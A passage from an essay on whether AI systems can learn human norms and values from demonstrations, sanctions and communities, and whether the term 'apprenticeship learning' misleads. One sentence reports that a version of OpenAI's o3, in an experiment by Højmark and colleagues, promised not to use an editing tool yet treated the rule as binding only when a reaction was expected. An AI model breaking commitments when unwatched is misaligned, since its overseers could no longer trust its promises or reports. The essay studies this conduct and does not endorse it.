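They tried it on two small problems, running the search 20 times for each. In one, the demonstrator kept trying to bring about a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. When the program scored formulas by what had happened, 18 of the 20 runs favoured a formula that nothing could satisfy. When it scored them by the actions the demonstrator had chosen, all 20 runs found the correct rule, that the state should always be good. This supports the claim that intentions matter and suggests that a program can sometimes infer them from actions.

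In the other problem, a robot cleaned a room and recharged its battery when necessary. The program never recovered the rule the researchers had used, which was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. It found simpler rules that explained the behaviour at least as well, such as one requiring that the room always eventually be clean. When the program scored formulas by the robot's actions, a run took about nine hours on average, although this world had only 77 states.

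Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that a reward function could represent both tasks, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably find it faster. Their experiments show that a program can extract readable rules from behaviour, but neither tests the kind of norm that motivated the method, and a formula that fits one demonstrator might describe a habit rather than a norm.

### Learning from sanctions

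In the tailor's shop, a newcomer who reaches for the offcuts may hear "put that back". That correction can reveal a rule about offcuts that hundreds of correctly lined pockets did not. If two tailors then argue over whether the rule covers scraps too small to use, the newcomer also learns where the rule is uncertain.

Leibo and colleagues centre their account on such reactions. They define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm exists when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages a behaviour or discourages its opposite, and when the pattern holds among strangers as well as friends. On this definition, a recording in which nobody breaks a norm or is praised for keeping one leaves out the sanctioning that makes the behaviour a norm.

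Language models can also learn norms from text, because people write a great deal about what they object to. Complaints, advice columns and court judgments describe breaches and how others reacted. Leibo and colleagues note that language models already distinguish a stray sweet wrapper, which is rubbish, from a stray phone, which probably isn't. Safety researchers once expected this distinction to be hard to teach. Text helps less with norms that people cannot put into words precisely, such as how close to stand to someone, or with the customs of a small workshop that nobody has written about.

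Simulations show how programs can learn from sanctions. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues placed reinforcement learning agents in a world with several kinds of berry, one of which was poisonous but slow to take effect. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished anyone who ate it. Adding a taboo against a harmless berry improved the group's results further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. The researchers chose the taboos themselves, so the experiment shows how agents can learn a norm but not how a community arrives at a sensible one. An agent that learned only from the punishments would also be unable to tell which taboo prevented harm.

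Leibo and colleagues suggest that an online community could train its own chatbot in a similar way. Members could criticise the bot when it behaved badly, or criticise one another where the bot could learn from the exchange. Everyone would benefit from a well-behaved bot, so each member would be tempted to leave the work to others. But members who take the trouble to enforce a norm show that they belong to the group, which gives them some reason to do it.

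Sanctions can also keep a learner up to date with changing norms. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods capture people's preferences as they were when the data was collected, while norms keep changing after the model's release. An apprentice who stays in the shop will notice when the other tailors stop objecting to something.

### Aligning systems with roles and communities

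Researchers have proposed training AI systems to meet shared standards instead of individual preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that ratings already work this way to some extent. A rater who picks one answer over another is usually judging whether it meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than expressing a personal preference. They propose that a system should follow the norms suited to its job, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

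The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what the user wants and leaves hard personal choices to the user. It considers both the request and the values behind it, and it may refuse to help someone hurt others. Similarly, an apprentice tailor has to make trousers to the trade's standard even if a customer would accept worse.

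When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its norms. They expect this to be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences. A machine would also have less to learn, since it could follow a limited set of norms without inferring what everybody wants. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a related idea for systems with limited time and computing power. Such systems would approximate the agreement people would reach, choosing less demanding methods to suit the situation.

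Leibo and colleagues place more weight on separate communities. In their view, people who disagree deeply can live together because they have laws, courts and customs for settling conflicts, so societies don't depend on a hidden set of shared values. Leibo and colleagues therefore imagine many communities adapting copies of the same base model, while its provider remains responsible for basic safety and legal safeguards. For example, a copy adapted for comedy writers could swear even if the one for kindergarten teachers could not.

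There is some evidence that this kind of adaptation works. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on data from particular Reddit forums produced answers that those communities preferred. Fine-tuning is imitation, so the learner may be able to pick up some standards just from examples from the right community. But if a forum's moderators have deleted the worst posts, those examples will have the same gap as the tailor's recording.

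One objection is that communities can have bad standards. Leibo and colleagues accept this, noting that people once considered slavery appropriate and that current norms lead women to take on more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work. An extremist network could also instruct its copy of a model to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues think there is no single answer to when the provider should prevent such uses.

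*Position*, a 2026 workshop paper, responds to the problem of harmful preferences by proposing that systems could adapt to different values as long as they met a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This would rule out Holocaust denial, but the lawfulness requirement would not have ruled out slavery where it was legal.

People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that groups can use separate systems where these do little harm to outsiders. Somebody would still have to decide what the hypothetical agreement contained, and people who took no part in it would have little chance to correct mistakes.

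Role-based standards can also conflict with what users want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows such standards to override preferences in some circumstances, which may protect users but gives considerable power to whoever defines the role. The paper describes a way to share that power, in which developers gather a model's principles through public deliberation and can revise them as views change.

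### Should a machine be a member?

Members of a trade have duties and a say over its standards, and they also share in the consequences of their work. A tailor who ruins a customer's cloth has to answer for it and may lose business, whereas a trained program loses nothing. Its developers can subtract reward for ruined cloth, but the simulated shoplifter also faced a penalty and only traded it off against the value of the trinket.

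Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a reason not to put a machine in a human's position. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. If it adopted the person's reward function, it might try to drink the coffee. In their paperclip and staple game, the robot instead gets its reward when the person gets what they want.

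A robot might learn norms in the same detached way, as facts about other people. It would know that tailors return offcuts and that they object when somebody doesn't. This leaves out that people also treat norms as reasons to act, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explains in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Someone who watches a busy street can learn that traffic usually stops at a red light, but for the drivers the light is also a reason to stop. Immanuel Kant made a stronger claim about morality, that its law binds us only because we give it to ourselves. If Kant's claim holds for norms in general, a robot that merely predicts the tailors' reactions isn't bound by their norm.

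An agent that treats a norm only as a prediction of how other people will react has no reason to comply when it expects no reaction. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of OpenAI's o3 behaved somewhat like this when it promised not to use the editing tool.

However, the coffee argument is about wants, and a norm is a standard for conduct. A robot that doesn't want coffee, or a tailor's income or reputation, can still treat "return the offcuts" as a rule for its own behaviour. Following a rule also doesn't give the robot a right to change it. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if most citizens obeyed it for their own reasons, as long as its officials accepted its basic rules as common standards. A trade could similarly require machines to follow its standards while its human members kept control of them.

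Leibo and colleagues point out that whether an AI system belongs to a political community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member. But AI systems can influence norms without being members. If a companion chatbot plays along with someone's extremist jokes, that person may conclude that such jokes are normal.

Machines can also contribute to people's decisions by making proposals that people accept or reject. Leibo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played an economic game and voted on ways of redistributing the money. A program trained on a model of their votes designed a new policy, which won a majority vote among new players.

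This arrangement would give machines duties and some influence, but no vote. Human apprentices often accept a similar position, partly because they expect to have a say later. A machine's position would be permanent, which is easy to justify if the machine has no interests and much harder if it does.

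## Does the shared word mislead arguments about learning values from demonstration?

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", which he called wishful mnemonics. His remedy was to rename the part "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed it understood something.

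Apprenticeship learning can be put through the same test. Wherever an argument uses the term, replace it with "matching an expert's feature expectations", which is what Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does. If the conclusion still follows, the word did no harm. If it doesn't, the argument was borrowing from what readers know about human apprentices. (For authors who use the term in the wide sense, "copying recorded behaviour" is a fairer replacement.)

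None of the authors discussed below argues outright that machines can learn values because the technique is called apprenticeship. When they do move from people to machines without justifying the step, they usually rely on other words, such as "imitation" and "experience".

### "People learn values this way, so machines can"

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) identifies learning from moral exemplars as one of five prominent themes in research on artificial virtue. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, come closest to connecting this theme with the word "apprenticeship". They write that children learn morals by imitating what they have grown up seeing. Because apprenticeship learning, which they equate with inverse reinforcement learning, is now available, they think researchers could reasonably attempt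 to build "similar" artificial systems.

After the substitution, the argument is that children imitate the people around them and a program can match an expert's feature expectations, so it is reasonable to try to build programs that learn from human behaviour. That conclusion still follows, because it takes little to show that something is reasonable to try, but the premises no longer support the word "similar".

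Seeamber and Badea rely on the similarity only briefly. They warn that a child with abusive parents might learn that abuse is right, and they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist remarks from Twitter users. In their proposal, a group of people chooses virtuous teachers, fixed rules filter the teachers' recorded actions, and a review board considers the consequences. People would therefore make many of the moral judgements before the program learned anything.

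In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) claim that imitation learning from moral exemplars can solve the problem of aligning machines with human values. In Aristotle's ethics, people acquire virtues through habit and experience. Berberich and Diepold add that people can learn good judgement by observing exemplary people, and they cite Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning as a way for a machine to do the same.

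A machine that only matches an exemplar's feature expectations doesn't necessarily have a virtue in Aristotle's sense, which is a disposition of character. But Berberich and Diepold set that question aside and are willing to call a machine moral if people can't distinguish its moral behaviour from a human's. Most of the argument still holds in this more modest sense, provided that the features cover everything that matters morally.

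Berberich and Diepold give the example of an elderly woman getting on a bus with no free seats. They argue that deciding what to do is easy, but noticing that something needs to be done is much harder. In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the designer chooses the features, so the designer has already done the noticing. Berberich and Diepold suggest using other kinds of machine learning for that part.

The weakest step in their paper depends on a different word, "experience". They write that machine learning improves a machine's performance through experience and that people improve their virtues through experience, so a virtuous machine appears possible "if one equates the task performance with virtuous actions". But a program's experience can be a data set, while that of Aristotle's young man is years of dealing with other people. They openly state that their argument depends on equating performance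 with virtuous action, but that assumption contains most of the conclusion.

They also suggest collecting the data by recording the actions of many ordinary people in a set of test situations. They expect these people to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. That is probably true, but the program would then learn how people behave when they are being watched.

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system could learn a community's values as a child raised there does. They make this comparison without mentioning apprenticeship, and they tested inverse reinforcement learning as the method. In their online cooking game, 300 American adults could give onions to a player with a worse kitchen, though this lowered their own score. In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per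 soup they delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14.

The researchers inferred a reward function for each group. The Latino group's function put more value on sharing, and this remained true in six new kitchen layouts. It also led a program to donate more often in a separate problem about money. For that problem, the researchers had to translate the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource". They didn't check whether the two groups would differ in the same way when donating money.

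Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington (2025) that the team wanted to find out whether an AI system can "learn values the way children do". The program inferred how much weight two groups gave to features that the researchers had chosen, and those weights carried over to a new problem once the researchers had relabelled the features. This is a useful result about group averages, but it is not evidence that children learn this way. The people in the study also learned in a way that the programs could not, since participants who had received help in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while those who had received none hardly changed.

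Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that one game is narrow evidence. They cite research in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher presented it as a local gift-giving tradition. A weight on sharing onions learned from a game may therefore be a poor guide to what the same people would do in a situation they recognise as having its own customs.

### Children in forager societies

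Some anthropologists have also compared human learning to machine learning. In Scientific American's *What Do Machine Learning and Hunter-Gatherer Children Have in Common?*, Gul Deniz Salali describes fieldwork among the Mbendjele, hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin. Teaching accounted for only 6% of the learning episodes that Salali's team observed. Toddlers mostly learned by exploring, observing and copying. An adult might hand a child a tool and watch without interfering, and the child would adjust based on the results. Salali sees a striking similarity with neural networks, which also improve through feedback on their output.

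Both learners get little explicit instruction, but they differ in how much company they have. Salali's main example of a machine is AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, with nobody to observe or copy. Mbendjele children are hardly ever alone, and from the age of four they learn mostly in mixed-age playgroups.

Thomas and Veldhuis, in *What If Machines Could Learn the Way Children Do?*, look to forager children for ideas about building better machines, though they concede that today's machines have "no culture to speak of". They also report that children overimitate, copying the irrelevant steps in a demonstration along with the useful ones, which complicates any comparison with inverse reinforcement learning. Overimitation may help to preserve customs whose point nobody remembers. A program that infers a reward function and then looks for the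 best policy would tend to drop a useless step, unless a feature recorded it. The word "imitation" covers both a robot that stacks boxes, where dropping the step is an advantage, and a learner of customs, where it could be a serious fault.

### The driving lesson

Abbeel and Ng's comparison with teaching a young adult to drive conveys well why they prefer demonstrating to stating a reward function. But most driving lessons also involve a lot of ordinary talk. A passenger who says "you're too close to that lorry" is telling the learner what to pay attention to, without demonstrating anything or stating a reward function. In the algorithm, the designer decides what the learner should pay attention to before the learning starts.

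Apprenticeship learning also has no close counterpart to the driving test. The examiner did not teach the learner and applies a standard the teacher did not set, whereas the algorithm's only built-in test is how close it comes to the demonstrator. Finally, the authorities can withdraw the licence, so the new driver still has a reason to drive well once the lessons end.

These omissions don't damage the paper, because its proofs don't use the analogy. Readers who want to extend the technique from driving to values may get more encouragement from another passage, in which Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If this is as true of honesty as it is of driving, a program with the right reward function has everything there is to learn about honesty. That is a much bigger assumption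 than anything the word "apprenticeship" suggests, and renaming the technique would not remove it.

### Russell's case needs no apprentice

The best-known argument for learning about human values from behaviour passes the test because it doesn't use the word "apprenticeship". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start uncertain about those preferences. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

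Learning values from demonstration treats what people do as evidence of what they want. It is evidence if what people want affects what they do, but how good it is depends on how well the observer understands how wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection applies here in full, but it would apply whatever the method was called.

"Behaviour" in Russell's third principle also covers far more than demonstrations, including voting and complaining about a bad haircut. Doubt that a machine could learn much from recordings of experts at work is therefore not by itself a reason to reject the principle.

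The conclusion also differs from Berberich and Diepold's. Russell's machine learns what people prefer but does not need to adopt those preferences. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell responds to the criticism that no single set of values suits everyone by saying he knew of nobody working on alignment who thought there was one universal set to put into a machine. According to the magazine, he regards trying to impart values and ethics to AI as dangerous folly.

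A 2015 article by Russell and two co-authors lists as alternatives a system that infers someone's preferences by observing their behaviour and one whose design is "explicitly inspired by the way humans acquire ethical values" (quoted in Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*). A reader who takes the term "apprenticeship learning" literally could easily confuse the two.

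### "No community, so no values"

The comparison can also mislead people into underrating machines. They might argue that a program trained on recordings can't learn values because human apprentices learn the values of a trade by working among other practitioners, which the program doesn't do. It is hard to find anyone who argues this so directly. Arnold and colleagues come fairly close when they criticize inverse reinforcement learning, but their objection is to what a reward function can represent, and they think machines could learn norms in another form.

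With the plainer wording, the premise is that a program matching an expert's feature expectations has no community, which is true. The conclusion follows only if every learner needs a community to acquire values. Studies of tailors and midwives can't establish this, because they describe how people happen to acquire them. People learn their first language by living among its speakers, but a student who already has one language can learn to read Latin from books. This example shows that a learner can do without the community it is learning about, but leaves open whether it could do without any community.

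The answer depends largely on what "learning values" means. A learner needs evidence about tailors to know that they return offcuts, and an old court record might supply it. It needs suitable training to return offcuts reliably. Neither obviously requires the company of other tailors, but being entitled to argue with them about the rule probably does, because only they can grant that right. The inference is therefore strongest for a kind of learning that Russell's proposal doesn't call for.

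The claim that machines have no community may not stay true either. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes that programs should acquire stable, virtue-like habits by social learning in a group of agents, from imperfect but "normatively informed" exemplars. The paper is a critique and a roadmap, so it can't settle whether a group of programs would do for a machine what a workshop does for an apprentice.

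### From "is" to "ought"

If a program correctly infers that the tailors in a certain street overcharge strangers, it doesn't follow that they ought to. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Tae Wan Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) make the general objection that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what is right. Observation can reveal what people value, in the sense of what they find desirable, but it can't yield ethical principles, and so neither can a method based only on inverse reinforcement learning.

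The objection still holds when we substitute the plainer phrase, and it is easier to see. An expert's feature expectations describe what the expert did, whereas an apprentice is supposed to learn how the work *should* be done. The word "apprenticeship" seems most likely to mislead here, because it suggests that a recording of the work includes the standard for judging it.

One reply is to add the missing premise, that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues agreed in 2018 that this would allow a conclusion about what machines ought to do, but they rejected the premise. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. If designers keep the bad examples out of the data, they are selecting by their own principles, which they ought to state and defend.

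Kim and colleagues give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, so they suggest that the same method could produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostled its way through a crowded New York pavement.

A designer could adopt a narrower premise that is harder to reject: the wheelchair ought to pass people the way considerate pedestrians in that town do. "Considerate" is a moral judgement that did not come from the recordings and does not need to, but the designer still needs them to find out which side people pass on.

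Russell's principles allow a similar answer to the objection. The designers decide that machines should serve people's preferences, and people's behaviour then provides the facts about those preferences. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that assistance games, which take this approach, move the gap between "is" and "ought" without closing it. One example is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game with paperclips and staples. The paper extends the objection to every method that learns from data, including training on human ratings and on written principles, because the training signal always describes what somebody chose or whether an output fits an instruction.

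The objection seems correct, but relocating the gap is still useful. A doctor who asks what a patient wants is relying on the principle that patients' wishes count. Nobody derived that principle from a survey of patients, but the doctor can still ask. The objection does establish that somebody has to defend the principle, and that collecting more data is not a way to defend it.

If the gap made it impossible to acquire values by watching people, human apprentices could not acquire them either. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by separating how someone comes to hold a principle from what justifies it. They accept that parents successfully teach children by rewarding good behaviour, and say only that this does not amount to ethical reasoning. Their argument therefore leaves open whether machines can learn human values from demonstrations. It shows only that values learned this way are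 not guaranteed to be good, which is equally true for the apprentice of a dishonest master.

Their own solution starts from principles and uses observation to apply them. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. Under their generalisation principle, the theft is wrong unless the thief can rationally believe that those reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted the same way. They would not hold, because the shop would put in security and nobody could get away with it. Whether the shop would do so is a factual question that a poll or other evidence might help answer.

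This handles the shoplifter well, and much better than Arnold and colleagues' simulated shopper, which stole whenever the odds were good. But it depends on accepting the principle, which Kim and colleagues say they are not trying to defend in detail. They criticise a rival approach because thoughtful experts disagree about values, but the same objection applies to their own approach, since thoughtful experts also disagree about its principles.

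### The term returns to people

In one case, Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021) applied the machine-learning term to human learners. In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they asked whether a reward function inferred from one person's play could improve another person's, which they call human-to-human apprenticeship learning.

Players had 15 seconds to touch targets with a mouse cursor. About five targets appeared each second, and each vanished after one second. In the first game, every target was worth one point. In the second, each target was worth zero to two points, and the more filled in it looked, the more it was worth. The researchers told players to score as many points as possible, but they measured the number of targets touched.

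To set the point values, the researchers picked two "experts" from 100 candidates. The high performer had touched 64 and 58 targets in two games, and the low performer 20 and 21. An algorithm based on Abbeel and Ng's projection method inferred two reward functions from each. A target's value could depend on its position and the cursor's movement, so it changed during play. They expected the high performer's reward functions to raise performance and the low performer's to reduce it. A control group played with every target worth one point.

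| Source of the point values | Average touched, experiment 1 | Average touched, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, all targets equal | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| High performer, version A | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| High performer, version B | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Low performer, version A | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Low performer, version B | 30.0 | 33.0 |

In the first experiment, the researchers analysed 1,078 players, and version A of the high performer's rewards gave a significant improvement (p = 0.035). But they had assigned players to groups by when they signed up. In the second experiment, they assigned 2,021 players at random, and the improvement almost disappeared (p = 0.374). The only significant gain this time came from version A of the low performer's rewards (p = 0.034). It was tiny, and correcting for the four comparisons would have raised the p-value to about 0.14.

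Rucker and colleagues' second experiment, which is the better one, doesn't support their conclusion that rewards learned from human experts can improve people's performance. If anything helped, it was a reward function inferred from someone who was bad at the game. That function also matched this person's behavior poorly, since a simulated player trained on it touched targets more often than even the high performer had.

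The term clearly fails the substitution test here, because the players did not match an expert's feature expectations and nobody measured whether they did. Rucker and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their use of the term "colloquial". They had also altered the reward functions to make them easier for people to follow, so even in theory the functions no longer led to the expert's feature expectations.

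It also wasn't an apprenticeship in the ordinary sense. The players responded to changed incentives for 15 seconds, without ever seeing the expert play or receiving comments on their attempts. Someone who read only the title would expect something quite different, but the paper itself is careful. It does not assume that an inferred reward function captures what a person finds rewarding, and treats the function simply as information about behaviour.

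### Do names matter?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived McDermott's complaint in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argues that words such as "learn" and "understand", and tests named after human abilities, mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing.

The shared word is usually defended on the grounds that a technical term means whatever its users define it to mean. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and physicists don't infer anything about the porter's effort from that. Abbeel and Ng define apprenticeship learning in the sentence that introduces it, and Berberich and Diepold explain it as a combination of inverse and ordinary reinforcement learning. Judging by the arguments above, the defence is mostly right about specialists. The doubtful steps in their arguments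 depend on assumptions about experience, childhood or reward functions, which a new name would not remove.

The argument that a definition prevents confusion is less convincing for readers who never see the definition, and proposals about human values attract many such readers. Experiments on the effects of wording have had mixed results. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, ran two studies with 397 and 622 participants. Changing the term for a decision-making system changed how complex laypeople thought it was and how much they trusted it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of invented products in either human-like or plainer language. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product.

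Neither team tested the name "apprenticeship learning", and trust is not quite the right thing to measure. A better experiment would be to describe Abbeel and Ng's method to two groups of readers, calling it "apprenticeship learning" for one and "feature matching" for the other, and then ask both groups what the program would do if its expert were a bad driver.
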